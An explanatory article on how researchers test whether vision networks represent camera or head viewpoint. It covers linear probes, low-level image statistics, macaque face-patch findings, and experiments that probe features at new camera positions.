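# What vision networks represent about viewpoint, and how to tell a high-level representation from low-level image statistics

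## Viewpoint, representation and low-level image statistics

A vision network is an artificial neural network that takes an image as input and computes something from it, such as the name of an object, a match with a caption or a less noisy copy of the image. Because scenes are three-dimensional, the same head or chair produces very different pixels when the camera moves around it. *Viewpoint* is the direction from which a camera sees an object or scene, usually given as an angle; for heads, it is the rotation to the left or right. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience report that the internal activity of vision networks carries information about viewpoint, even when the networks were trained without viewpoint labels. These reports are hard to interpret because a change of viewpoint also changes very simple properties of the image.

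A simple formula can predict whether a photographed head faces left or right from the activity in one hidden layer of a network, but the average brightness of the left half of the photograph also predicts it. Skin tends to be brighter than hair, so the left half brightens as the face turns towards that side. *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies* (Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues, 2024) examined two popular face databases, with 125 people in all and five views of each person from one profile to the other. A straight-line trend over head angle accounted for an average of 66% of the variance in the paper's measures of brightness and contrast in the left half.

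To represent viewpoint, a hidden layer must do more than allow viewpoint to be predicted. The average brightness of half a photograph can also predict viewpoint, but it doesn't represent it, since it would change just as readily if somebody moved a lamp. What else is required depends partly on the definition of representation. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, count an internal state as a representation if it carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, use a similar working rule, that one can reliably decode the information from the activity and that altering the activity alters behaviour in the expected way. The lamp example suggests a further requirement, that the activity still follow viewpoint when brightness is fixed. Neuroscientists have formal versions of these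 criteria, including the list in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022).

### Layers, units and feature vectors

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit outputs one number, its activation, which it calculates from the outputs of earlier layers. The hidden layers are those between the input and the final output. An image's *feature vector* in a given layer is the list of activations it produces there. In a layer with d units, this vector is a point in d-dimensional space, so we can study how the layer represents viewpoint by examining where the points for different views lie. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit's output affects another unit. A network is *frozen* when its weights no longer change.

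Five types of network matter for what follows:

- A *convolutional network* slides small filters over the image. Each filter yields a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter's pattern occurs. Later "fully connected" layers, whose units draw on every position at once, give up the grid. AlexNet, a much-studied example, has five convolutional layers and then three fully connected ones.
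- A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and passes information between tokens through a stack of blocks. Many versions add a CLS token, which gathers evidence from the whole image for the final answer.
- A *self-supervised encoder* learns from images without human labels. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learns by producing matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.
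- An *image-text encoder* such as CLIP learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.
- A *diffusion model* generates pictures by removing noise in steps. To obtain features from it, researchers add noise to an existing picture and record the activations while the network estimates that noise.

After choosing a network, the experimenter must still decide how to extract a representation from it. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) compared eight frozen models of the last three types on rendered scenes with two spheres. Ding averaged only the tokens inside an 18-pixel square at the centre of each sphere, and also had to choose a noise level for the diffusion models. The claim "DINOv2 encodes viewpoint" is therefore about a particular block and a particular way of reducing its tokens to one vector.

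### What turning a head does to the pixels

Low-level image statistics are quantities that one can compute from pixels without any knowledge of objects. For a greyscale image with N pixels of value I, the mean luminance is μ = (1/N) Σ I. Contrast is the spread of the values around that mean. Revsine and colleagues use the variance, (1/N) Σ (I − μ)², and other researchers use its square root, known as root-mean-square or RMS contrast. (Luminance is strictly a physical measure of light, and pixel values stand in for it.)

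Edge energy takes a little more computation and can be measured with Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the rim. Multiplying a filter by a piece of the image, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products gives a large result where the image has edges of the same orientation and spacing as the stripes. Revsine and colleagues applied 64 such filters, in four orientations and sixteen sizes, with settings that imitate neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Silhouette measures, such as the area and centre of the region that an object covers, are a borderline case because they require deciding which pixels belong to the object, though that takes very little knowledge on a plain background.

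All of these change when a head turns, and the pattern depends on which part of the picture is measured. In the left half, as above, the straight-line trend dominates, and a symmetric (quadratic) trend explains only 19% of the variance. Across the whole picture, the straight line explains 13% and the symmetric trend 62%. In both databases the front view was the brightest and had the lowest pixel contrast. Whole-image brightness is therefore nearly useless for telling left from right, but it separates a front view from a profile quite well. Average Gabor energy showed a significant symmetric trend in only one database, and the variance of Gabor energy across the picture showed one only in the other.

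The size of these imbalances also depends on how the experimenter prepares the pictures. Roux-Sibilon, Dumont and colleagues (2026), in *The view tolerance of human identity recognition depends on horizontal face information*, used 30 laser-scanned heads in seven views, with the hair and neck masked out. Face energy then ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 across views, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.08 to 0.18 across people. They then set the face pixels of every image to the same mean luminance and RMS contrast. This is a sensible precaution, but the distribution of light and dark across the two halves of the picture, and of energy across orientations, can still vary.

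Turning a head changes the orientation of the edges in its image. Roux-Sibilon and colleagues filtered face pictures to keep one range of orientations at a time, then used a simple program to match the faces by pixel correlation. In front views, the program identified people best from near-horizontal structure (brows, eyes, mouth). In profile, the useful structure shifted towards the vertical. They also suspect that the vertical range carries most of the information about head direction, but they did not test this because their experiment concerned identity.

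In Ding's scenes, the centres of both spheres stay on the same pixels as the camera moves, which removes the most obvious cue to viewing direction. A small predictor given only measurements of the spheres' outlines and shadows still recovered the viewing direction in new scenes, with an average error of 3.6 degrees along familiar camera paths. Linear predictors using the eight networks' hidden layers had errors of 2.1 to 6.9 degrees, so this comparison alone cannot distinguish the networks' features from simple measurements of outlines and shadows.

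### Three codes for viewpoint

Suppose that a unit receives three pictures of one head: a profile facing the left of the picture, a front view, and a profile facing right. Its activations might follow one of these patterns (the numbers are invented):

| Code | Facing left | Front | Facing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| View-tuned | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Mirror-symmetric | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| View-invariant | 10 | 10 | 10 |

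A *view-tuned* unit responds most to one viewpoint and less to views further from it. A *mirror-symmetric* unit responds similarly to a view and its left-right mirror view, but differently to other views. A *view-invariant* unit responds similarly to all views of the same object.

Differences in brightness alone can produce the patterns in the first two rows. A unit that averaged the pixels in the left half of the picture would give its highest value to the left-facing profile and its lowest to the right-facing one, so it would appear view-tuned. A unit that averaged the whole picture would give the two profiles about the same value and the front view a higher one, so it would appear mirror-symmetric. An even simpler unit, one whose output never changes, would produce the pattern in the third row. View invariance is therefore interesting only in a unit, or a population of units, that still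 distinguishes one object or person from another.

Invariance is easy to confuse with equivariance. Let f be the computation that turns an image x into feature maps, and let g be left-right mirroring. The computation is *reflection-invariant* if f(g(x)) = f(x), meaning that mirroring the image leaves the maps unchanged. It is *reflection-equivariant* if f(g(x)) = g(f(x)), meaning that mirroring the image mirrors the maps. For example, a feature map might be active at the tip of the nose, whichever way the nose points. Mirroring the photograph moves that activity to the other side of the map, so the response is equivariant but not invariant.

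Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, point out that a reflection-equivariant representation becomes reflection-invariant once position is ignored. Let f compute feature maps from an image x, let g be a mirror reflection, and let h be any operation that ignores position, such as the average over a map. If f is equivariant to reflection, then h(f(g(x))) = h(g(f(x))) = h(f(x)). The averaged output may still differ between a profile and a front view, because these are not mirror images of each other. Since heads are nearly symmetric, a mirrored left profile looks much like a right profile, and the result is mirror-symmetric tuning. Convolution alone does not guarantee equivariance to reflection. Sliding a filter makes the maps approximately follow shifts of the image, but an asymmetric filter responds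 differently to a mirrored pattern. The source of the symmetry is disputed. Farzmahdi and colleagues trace it in networks to learned features, while Revsine and colleagues trace its appearance in human brain scans to uneven brightness and contrast.

### The macaque face patches

The three categories come from recordings in monkeys. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) used brain scans to locate the face patches, six small regions along the macaque temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. They then recorded single neurons in four of the patches while the monkeys viewed images of 25 people in eight poses: left and right full profile, left and right half profile, facing straight ahead, facing up, facing down, and facing away.

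In the two middle patches, ML and MF, cells were view-tuned, and a cell that preferred profiles responded to only one of the two. Further forward, in patch AL, 92 of 215 cells responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to front views. In these cells, the response to the less preferred profile averaged 92% of the response to the preferred one. Freiwald and Tsao then used computer-generated heads at random rotations about three axes, and 43 of 57 AL cells had two separate response peaks at mirror-symmetric positions. Across the AL population, the two full profiles formed one cluster, the two half profiles another, and the straight, upward and downward views a third, so the grouping went somewhat beyond mirror pairs.

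In the most anterior patch, AM, responses depended only weakly on pose, apart from the back of the head, and 73% of the cells distinguished between people, against 45% in AL and 19% in ML and MF. The population response to a person in left profile was more similar to the response to the same person looking up than to the response to someone else in left profile. Comparing pixels tends to give the opposite ordering, because turning a head changes the image more than swapping one person for another in the same pose. Average response times rose from 88 milliseconds in ML/MF to 104 in AL and 124 in AM, which is consistent with processing in sequence from one patch to the next.

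Other researchers had already found mirror-symmetric cells in the temporal lobe. Freiwald and Tsao's new finding was a whole patch of them, AL, at an intermediate stage. They suggested that pooling mirror views might be a necessary step towards view invariance. Mirror views can also have similar whole-image brightness, so AL is the patch whose tuning is easiest to suspect of a low-level origin. However, 86% of AL cells distinguished faces from other objects, which a plain brightness detector would not do. A face-selective cell could still respond more strongly to some views because of their contrast.

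### Present, organised, used

Researchers use three main tools to study such questions in networks. A *probe* is a small predictor, usually linear, trained to predict viewpoint from frozen feature vectors. *Representational similarity analysis* measures the distance between the feature vectors of every pair of images and compares these distances with the pattern that a given code would produce. An image-computable *encoding model* predicts the response of a unit, a neuron or a voxel (a small cube of brain tissue in a scan) from features that it calculates from the image.

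Reports based on these tools often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a layer contains information about viewpoint, that it organises this information in a certain form, and that the network uses it.

It is easy to show that a network contains information about viewpoint, because the pixels already contain everything it can learn about viewpoint from a picture. Later layers can't add to this information, but they can make it easier to read. On new camera paths close to the familiar ones, linear predictors that Ding fitted to the network's input tokens erred by 10.7 to 40.1 degrees, while those fitted to a well-chosen hidden layer erred by 2.1 to 6.5 degrees. But a network can hold information in an accessible form without using it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing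 that no later step draws on. Brain research has a similar puzzle. Ritchie and colleagues note that decoders read the direction of motion better from scans of the primary visual cortex than from scans of a region called MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode motion direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

The three viewpoint codes are claims about the form a representation takes, which accurate decoding alone does not establish. Ding tested whether the features of all scenes trace out the viewing angle in one shared plane. This plane explained the most variance, 87%, in Stable Diffusion 3, the model with the least accurate linear predictor. It explained 53% in a masked autoencoder, a self-supervised encoder with one of the most accurate predictors. The share of a network's activity that a property explains also does not show how much the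 property matters. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned an easy and a hard classification perfectly. The easy one explained over half of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one explained about 5%.

To test whether a network uses the information a probe can read from it, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend removing or changing that information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this with a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a white grid. They ran the network on two pictures with different counts, copied the activations of selected tokens from one run into the other at a chosen layer, and checked whether the answer changed. In the final layers, a linear probe could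 read the count from the tokens at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet copying those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the probe could read the count only roughly from the same tokens, but copying just one of them could change the answer from one to two.

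## Training a probe to read viewpoint from hidden features

A probe can show only that a simple predictor can extract information about viewpoint from a layer's features. Showing even this requires choosing the test images carefully, because the probe's score depends on them as well as on the network.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the network, so that nothing in the experiment can teach it about viewpoint.
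2. Run n images with known viewpoints α₁, …, αₙ through the network. For each image, record the feature vector hᵢ, of length d, in one chosen layer.
3. Replace each angle with a point on a circle of radius 1, u(α) = (cos α, sin α).
4. Find the matrix W (two rows, d columns) and the offset b that minimise Σᵢ ‖u(αᵢ) − W hᵢ − b‖² + λ‖W‖².
5. For a new image with feature vector h, compute û = W h + b and convert it back to an angle, α̂ = atan2(û₂, û₁).
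6. On images that played no part in the fitting, average the error min(|α̂ − α|, 360° − |α̂ − α|), which measures the gap the short way round the circle.

Step 4 is ridge regression. The sum over images is ordinary least squares, and the term λ‖W‖² penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because a feature vector often has more entries than there are training images. In that case, infinitely many choices of W reproduce the training angles exactly, and most of them are useless on new images. With the means subtracted, the solution is W = UᵀH(HᵀH + λI)⁻¹, where the rows of H are the feature vectors and the rows of U are the target points.

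The experimenter still has to choose λ and the layer, and needs a separate set of images for that. Ding, for example, fitted probes on 33 scenes, used 7 others to make these choices, and kept 8 for the final test.

In step 5, atan2 gives the direction from the origin to the point û. It uses the signs of both coordinates, so it distinguishes opposite directions, which an ordinary arctangent of û₂/û₁ does not. For û = (−0.3, 0.3), atan2 gives 135 degrees and the arctangent gives −45. The length of û has no effect, so the angle doesn't change if the ridge penalty shrinks both coordinates by the same factor.

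### Why the target is a point on a circle

The probe predicts viewpoint as a point on the unit circle, (cos θ, sin θ), because angles wrap around at 360 degrees and squared error on the angle itself doesn't account for this. A chair seen from 359 degrees looks almost the same as one seen from 1 degree, yet the labels differ by 358. If the feature vectors are nearly identical, a least-squares probe trained on the angles predicts the average label, 180 degrees, which is the opposite side of the chair. The corresponding points on the circle are about (1, −0.017) and (1, 0.017), and their average, (1, 0), converts back to 0 degrees, midway between the two views.

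Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) met a related problem in *Orient Anything*, where they trained a whole network on two million rendered images to estimate the orientation of objects. Training had difficulty converging when the network regressed the angles directly. They got better results by having it output a probability for each one-degree bin, with a target that peaks at the true angle and falls off smoothly on both sides, including across the boundary between 359 and 1 degrees. Wrapping was probably only part of the problem, since they made a similar change for the polar angle, which runs from 0 to 180 degrees and doesn't wrap.

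Chance error is 90 degrees. If guesses are unrelated to the true angles and the angles cover the circle evenly, every error from 0 to 180 degrees (the largest possible) is equally likely, so the average is 90. An average well above 90 means the probe is systematically pointing the wrong way.

This benchmark fails when the viewpoints cover only part of the circle. For heads spread evenly between the two profiles, always answering "front" gives an average error of only 45 degrees. Many papers therefore report R², which is 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that on held-out images scores below 0. The raw angle also works as a target over this range, because it doesn't wrap around.

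Average error and R² can give very different impressions of the same probe. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (Shkolnikov, 2026) probed fourteen frozen networks for finger-joint angles, and some of them for head and object poses. The best finger probes had an average error of about 6.1 degrees, which sounds excellent, but their R² was only about 0.56. For the thumb, whose angle had a standard deviation of just 4.9 degrees, no network reached an R² of 0.2.

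### What a good score can hide

Keeping all the views of one object, person or scene in either the training set or the test set prevents a probe from simply interpolating between pictures of the same thing. If a camera circles a chair in one-degree steps and the pictures are split at random, nearly every test picture has a near copy in the training set. Shkolnikov separated people for head pose, with 16 for fitting and 4 for testing, but split the pictures for gaze direction at random, so the same 15 people could appear in both sets. Splitting by object does not show whether the probe works at camera positions outside its training range, which takes a separate test.

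Tuning a probe on the test images can also inflate its score. Shkolnikov chose the layer and the ridge penalty by their scores on the test images, then measured the effect with nested cross-validation, which keeps the images used for tuning separate from those used for scoring. DINOv2's R² on finger joints fell from 0.523 to 0.494, while R² for the five best encoders changed by no more than 0.006.

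A powerful enough probe can compute viewpoint itself, even if the features don't represent it. *Orient Anything* describes a network that computes orientation from pixels, but its success isn't evidence that pixels represent orientation. Linear probes are much more limited, but they can still memorise a great deal when they have more weights than training images. Shkolnikov restricted them further by limiting the weight matrix to a rank between 3 and 8, so that all the predictions depended on a few combinations of features.

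*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks for probes of language models, to measure how much of a probe's success could come from memorisation. The experimenter trains the same probe on arbitrary labels and measures how well it learns them. For viewpoint, one could divide the circle into 36 bins and shuffle their labels, so that views at 40 degrees are labelled 210 and views at 50 degrees are labelled 80, using the same shuffled labels for training and test images. A probe that does almost as well on these labels as on the true ones is memorising which label goes with each bin. Belinkov's 2022 review, *Probing Classifiers*, covers the wider debate about probing.

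Shkolnikov used a weaker check, shuffling the labels across individual images. The resulting R² was far below zero, but no probe of any size can predict held-out labels unrelated to the images. The check can catch a mistake in the experiment, though it provides little evidence about the probe's capacity.

A high score also needs something to compare it with, and different baselines isolate different explanations:

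- *The same probe on pixels or the input embedding* (the tokens before the first block) shows how much the network's layers add to what was already easy to read.
- *The same probe on an untrained network*, with random weights, shows how much comes from the architecture and the images without any learning.
- *A baseline decoder with a few simple measurements*, such as the brightness of each half of the picture or the area of a silhouette, shows whether a low-level cue would have been enough.

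A probe on raw pixels can be easy to beat even when the pixels contain a simple cue to viewpoint. Shkolnikov's pixel probe also had a deeply negative R², while always predicting the mean would have scored 0. His regression, with at least 50,000 inputs and a few thousand images, learned nothing that carried over to new pictures. The pixels may still contain an easy cue, like the outlines and shadows in Ding's scenes, so the score does not confirm, as he takes it to, that learned features add substantial value beyond low-level statistics.

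### Rotated photographs

Multimodal language models, which join an image encoder to a language model, do badly on questions about how far an object has been rotated. A popular explanation is that image-text encoders such as CLIP discard this information. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) tested this explanation by training linear probes on the encoders of four multimodal language models. It studied rotation within the picture plane, as when someone turns a photograph on a table. This rotation doesn't change the viewpoint, but the probing method is the same as for viewpoint.

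They rotated six photographs in one-degree steps to make 180 versions of each, and made 180 versions of three more scenes in which only an object turned. They also made nine sets of composites, in which a disc cut from one photograph turned through 360 steps in the middle of another. For each set, they fitted one ridge regression to the sine and another to the cosine, using 80% of the versions, and tested them on the other 20%.

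The average errors ranged from 0.36 to 2.85 degrees. The complete models were much less accurate. When Gopinath and colleagues asked how far the dog photograph had been rotated, LLaVA-OneVision answered "90 degrees" for 149 of the 180 versions, and Qwen2.5-VL did so for 142. On composites of a dog on a beach, only 3 of LLaVA 1.5's 58 usable answers were within 5 degrees of the correct angle.

However, the probes' test was easy. The split appears to have been random, in which case about 96% of the test versions had a training version exactly one degree away. Copying the angle of the most similar training version would then give an error of about one degree, provided that version was also the closest in angle. The probes' errors are of roughly that size.

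The probe's capacity is also a concern. LLaVA-OneVision's encoder produced about 3.4 million numbers for each picture, and Gopinath and colleagues used all of them as inputs to the regression. With 144 training pictures, that is over 23,000 weights per picture. They report no comparison with a pixel probe, an untrained encoder or a control task. A well-tuned pixel probe might have done as well, since a photograph's pixels change smoothly with viewpoint.

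The claim that the encoders discard rotation is still wrong, at least for these pictures, because no probe could have recovered information that was gone. A pixel baseline would not change that. But the language model needs one rule that works for any photograph, whereas each probe only needed a rule for a single photograph or composite. The experiment therefore does not show whether the encoders have a general code for orientation that a language model could use.

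Two further results suggest that the probes relied on something quite specific to each set. Shrinking the rotating disc didn't make the errors larger. With a dog in a disc 18 pixels wide, in a 500 by 375 pixel picture, the average error was 0.5 to 0.7 degrees. This accuracy is unlikely to depend on recognising which way up the dog is, since a fixed patch of light and dark turning in a fixed place would be enough to produce it.

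Rotating the background also ruined the predictions. On patterned backgrounds such as grids and chessboards, probes trained on images where only the disc turned had errors of 78 to 97 degrees, roughly chance, when the disc and background both turned. After Gopinath and colleagues added rotated backgrounds to the training set, the errors fell to between 1.3 and 3.9 degrees, even when the test used a different background pattern. So the encoders' features did support a more general readout, but the probes didn't learn it from the original training images.

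Gopinath and colleagues suggest that the language models fail because the encoders spread the information across too many features. They copied feature values from a picture rotated by 9 degrees into the features of other versions, and counted how many were needed for the probe to predict 9 degrees. For LLaVA-OneVision, it took at least 540,000. However, this count depends partly on the probe, because ridge regression itself spreads weight over many features whenever they carry similar information. Its penalty is smaller for many small weights than for one large one.

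Shkolnikov's results on finger joints suggest that the language model lacked training. The best text answers were off by 20 degrees, compared with 6.1 for the best probe. This comparison favours the probe, which had 6,400 labelled examples, while the text prompt had three. After Shkolnikov fine-tuned one model, Gemma 3, on 2,000 labelled images, its text answers were off by 6.5 degrees, about the same as a probe on the model's frozen features.

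### Camera motion and the capacity of the probe

Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, studied camera motion in videos of rooms and found that the answer depended heavily on the probe. A camera's motion between two frames has six components, three for the change of position (translation) and three for the rotation. Chen and colleagues write them as a vector ΔP and first ask whether one linear map can recover them from the change in the features:

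ΔP ≈ W(z₍t+s₎ − z₍t₎)

Here z₍t₎ is the feature vector of frame t, and s is the number of frames between the two pictures. W was fitted on the first 80% of each video and tested on the rest, which keeps most near copies of the training frames out of the test.

The linear map failed for almost all the features. With DINOv2-B, the base-sized version of DINOv2, R² was −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the average motion. Of the 17 sets of network features, only those from CLIP (0.07) and the video model V-JEPA 2.1 (0.09) gave a positive R². Raw pixels gave −5.29.

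They then put a small nonlinear network φ, which they call an adapter, between the features and the linear map:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₍t+s₎) − φ(z₍t₎))

The adapter φ processes each frame separately, compressing its feature vector first to 64 numbers and then to 20. With it, DINOv2-B reached an R² of about 0.61, averaged over three rooms. Applying φ to the difference between the feature vectors, instead of applying it to each vector and then taking the difference, lowered R² to 0.48.

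The adapter may have computed the camera's motion rather than read it from the features. For DINOv2-B, the adapter and its readout have about 51,000 weights, compared with about 4,600 for the linear map, so they can compute more. Chen and colleagues also prove that a suitable adapter exists if, roughly, the features change smoothly with the camera's pose, change with every small movement, and differ between any two poses. (A residual error remains because the result of several rotations depends on their order.) These conditions are quite weak, and the pixels of a richly textured room would come close to meeting them, so the existence of an adapter is weak evidence about a network.

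The controls are more informative. The same kind of adapter scored −0.12 on an untrained DINOv2-B and strongly negative on raw pixels. This is good evidence that training made camera motion easier to learn from the features, enough for a small network to learn it from about 1,200 frames. It doesn't show that equal steps in the features themselves correspond to equal camera movements, and the failure of the linear map counts against that stronger claim.

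The figure of 0.61 also comes from favourable rooms. When Chen and colleagues fitted separate adapters in 707 rooms from the same collection, DINOv2 had a positive R² in 31% of them and exceeded 0.3 in only 3%. They attribute much of this to short videos and bare walls, and the adapters did succeed in 81% of scenes with more than 1,000 frame pairs. They also trained shared adapters and tested them on 31 new rooms. R² was positive in about 18% of the new rooms after training on 5 rooms, and in 50% after training on 200.

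The adapter recovered rotation more reliably than translation. Across 3,328 settings of the adapter, R² was positive for rotation in 88%, for translation in 72%, and for the distance moved in only 27%. The difference between rotation and translation largely disappears with careful tuning. The best-tuned adapter scored 0.59 on rotation and 0.63 on translation.

Translation is harder to recover than rotation because its effect on the image depends on depth. For a given rotation of the camera on the spot, each pixel's shift depends only on its position in the image and the focal length of the lens. When the camera steps sideways, the shift is proportional to 1/Z, where Z is depth, so nearby objects move further across the image than distant ones. Doubling both the step and all the depths would produce the same shifts, so a network can recover the distance moved only with some knowledge of how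 large things usually are. A camera that circles an object both moves and turns, so this kind of viewpoint change involves translation as well as rotation.

Ranking networks by their probe scores can be misleading. When Chen and colleagues trained four copies of DINOv2-B on the same video with identical settings, the adapter's R² ranged from 0.08 to 0.35.

### New people and new streets

Probes face a more realistic test when they have to work on people or places that were absent from the training set. Shkolnikov's head-pose probes had to do this, and they also used a much smaller input than those of Gopinath and colleagues, a single vector averaged over the tokens of each picture. The results varied greatly with the kind of rotation:

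| R² on four new people | Turning left or right | Nodding | Tilting towards a shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The linear probes recovered left-right turning moderately well from two of the three networks. They recovered almost nothing about head tilt. When the face is frontal, tilting the head is a rotation in the picture plane, the same kind of rotation that Gopinath and colleagues recovered to within 3 degrees. The experiments differ in too many ways to single out one cause for the different results, but they show that a small error on one rotated photograph is little evidence of how accurate a probe will be on new people.

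Shkolnikov got much better results by replacing the plain average with attention pooling, in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. The average R² for DINOv2 rose from 0.53 to 0.89, and its score for tilting rose from 0.05 to 0.78. He argues that the information is in the tokens that cover the face, and that a plain average dilutes it with background. This is plausible, since the heads fill only part of these pictures. But attention pooling also gives the probe more capacity, and Shkolnikov used the test images to decide when to stop training it, which inflates the score.

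His other evidence for the explanation is weak. Removing the 100 tokens with the largest activations lowered DINOv3's R² by 0.126, but removing 100 random tokens lowered it by nearly as much, 0.107. For left-right turning, a decoder given only the brightness of each picture's left and right halves would be a stronger low-level baseline than the raw-pixel probe.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) controlled the images more tightly, using a driving simulator to make matched street scenes that differed only in whether a pedestrian, or a bicycle, was heading left or right. Heading is a coarse, two-way version of viewpoint here. They fitted probes on scenes from eight towns, tuned them on a ninth and tested them on a tenth, so memorising a street would not help. The table gives the range of accuracy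 over six small vision-language models with the pedestrian or bicycle 5 metres away. Guessing would score 50%.

| Accuracy at 5 metres | Pedestrian | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer of the image encoder | 56.2–70.8% | 70.1–86.2% |
| Probe on the last layer of the language model | 60.5–66.7% | 75.0–87.0% |
| The model's own answer | 45.0–53.0% | 38.0–50.0% |

For comparison, probes on the same encoder layer detected whether a pedestrian was present with 93 to 100% accuracy. With only 100 test images in each comparison, the lowest score for pedestrian direction is hard to distinguish from guessing. The probes did better on bicycle direction, where the results show the familiar gap between what a probe can recover and what the model answers. When the bicycle was 20 metres away, the probes could no longer recover its direction either.

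Some of the poor results probably arise because the encoder probes in the table used an average over all the image tokens. Like averaging a feature map, this discards position, so a feature that responds equally to a pattern and its mirror image has nearly the same average for a pedestrian walking left as for one walking right. When Theodoridis and colleagues averaged the left and right parts of the picture separately, the probes recovered direction better at short range, especially for bicycles in two of the models, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL. They conclude that these encoders preserve direction in the spatial arrangement of their tokens, not along a separate axis in feature space.

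They also compared the weights of the pedestrian and bicycle probes in the last layer of the language models. If the models had a general code for heading left or right, the two sets of weights should have been similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, never exceeded about 0.2. Adding the probes' weights to the models' activations could change what the models wrote about whether an object was present, how many there were and which side of the road a pedestrian was on, but it didn't have the expected effect on what they wrote about which way a pedestrian or bicycle was heading.

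## Probes at new camera positions, and edits to the network

A probe can work on new people and streets when the camera positions are familiar. Along the familiar camera paths in Ding's scenes, measurements of outlines and shadows predicted the viewing direction about as accurately as the networks' hidden layers did. Ding also tested both at camera positions outside the range used to fit them, to distinguish what the hidden layers represent from these simpler measurements.

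### Two spheres on a checkered floor

Each of the 48 scenes contains a red sphere and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, under a lamp that casts shadows. The renderer calculates a focal length and camera orientation for every camera position so that the spheres' centres stay on the same pixels. The spheres' apparent size, shading and shadows still change, as does the look of the floor.

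The label α is the camera's horizontal angle relative to the pair of spheres. It is 0 degrees when the camera faces the pair squarely and 90 degrees when the camera looks along the line from the red sphere to the blue one.

In each scene, the camera follows ten paths with 14 views each. Seen from above, six are circles that pass through both spheres, and four are ellipses around the midpoint of the pair. Ding fitted linear probes to views along the circles in the training scenes, then tested them on views along the ellipses in the test scenes. On the far side of the pair, the circles stay close to the spheres, so parts of the ellipses pass through positions where no training views were taken.

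*Coverage* is the range of camera positions used to fit a probe. To measure it, Ding expressed every camera position relative to the pair of spheres, in units of the distance between them, and found how far each test camera was from the nearest training camera. A view counts as inside coverage if this distance is below 0.25 (200 of the 448 test views) and as outside if it is at least 0.5 (203 views). The main comparison leaves out the other 45. The pretrained networks may well have been trained on similar views, so the test only measures whether a probe fitted at some camera positions also works at others.

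The baseline decoders received measurements instead of hidden features. The simpler one was linear and used the centre and area of each sphere's outline. The stronger one was a small neural network that also used the area, offset and shape of each shadow.

### Errors inside and outside coverage

| Average error in degrees (guessing gives 90) | Inside coverage | Outside coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 2.1 | 6.2 |
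| PixArt-α (diffusion transformer) | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| DINOv2 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| SigLIP | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| CLIP | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 (diffusion transformer) | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| Baseline: outlines and shadows, neural network | 2.4 | 63.4 |
| Baseline: outlines only, linear | 9.3 | 101.6 |

At camera positions inside coverage, the stronger baseline was more accurate than the probes on six of the eight networks. As on the familiar paths, we would expect a small error whether or not the features hold more than outlines and shadows.

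The predictions differ at camera positions that the training data don't cover. A decoder might rely on how much larger one sphere looks than the other. This relative size depends on distance as well as viewing direction, since a slightly nearer sphere looks much larger only when the camera is close. Each direction on the circles comes with a limited set of distances, so a rule that converts relative size into direction can work well there and fail on the far parts of the ellipses. If the features instead follow direction itself, the same linear rule should keep working. It did in seven of the eight networks, and the gap is large compared with the uncertainty from having only eight test scenes. The 95% interval for the stronger baseline runs from 46 to 78 degrees.

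This is good evidence against explanations based on the measurements Ding supplied, but weaker evidence against low-level explanations in general, because the baselines received no information about the floor. When Ding gave each scene a different floor, the error outside coverage rose from 6.5 to 39.8 degrees for PixArt-α and from 6.8 to 16.7 degrees for DINOv2. So the probes' success outside coverage depended partly on the floor, and a baseline that measured the slant and convergence of the floor's lines might have had an error well below 63 degrees. Small neural networks also tend to extrapolate badly regardless of their inputs, so some of the baselines' failure may be due to the decoder rather than the measurements.

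Ding also fitted probes to each network's input tokens, and these probes had errors of 73 to 98 degrees outside coverage. But the input tokens come from small squares inside the spheres, before the network has passed information between patches, while later tokens can draw on the whole picture. Probes on an untrained copy of each network, which also mixes information between patches, would better indicate how much training contributed.

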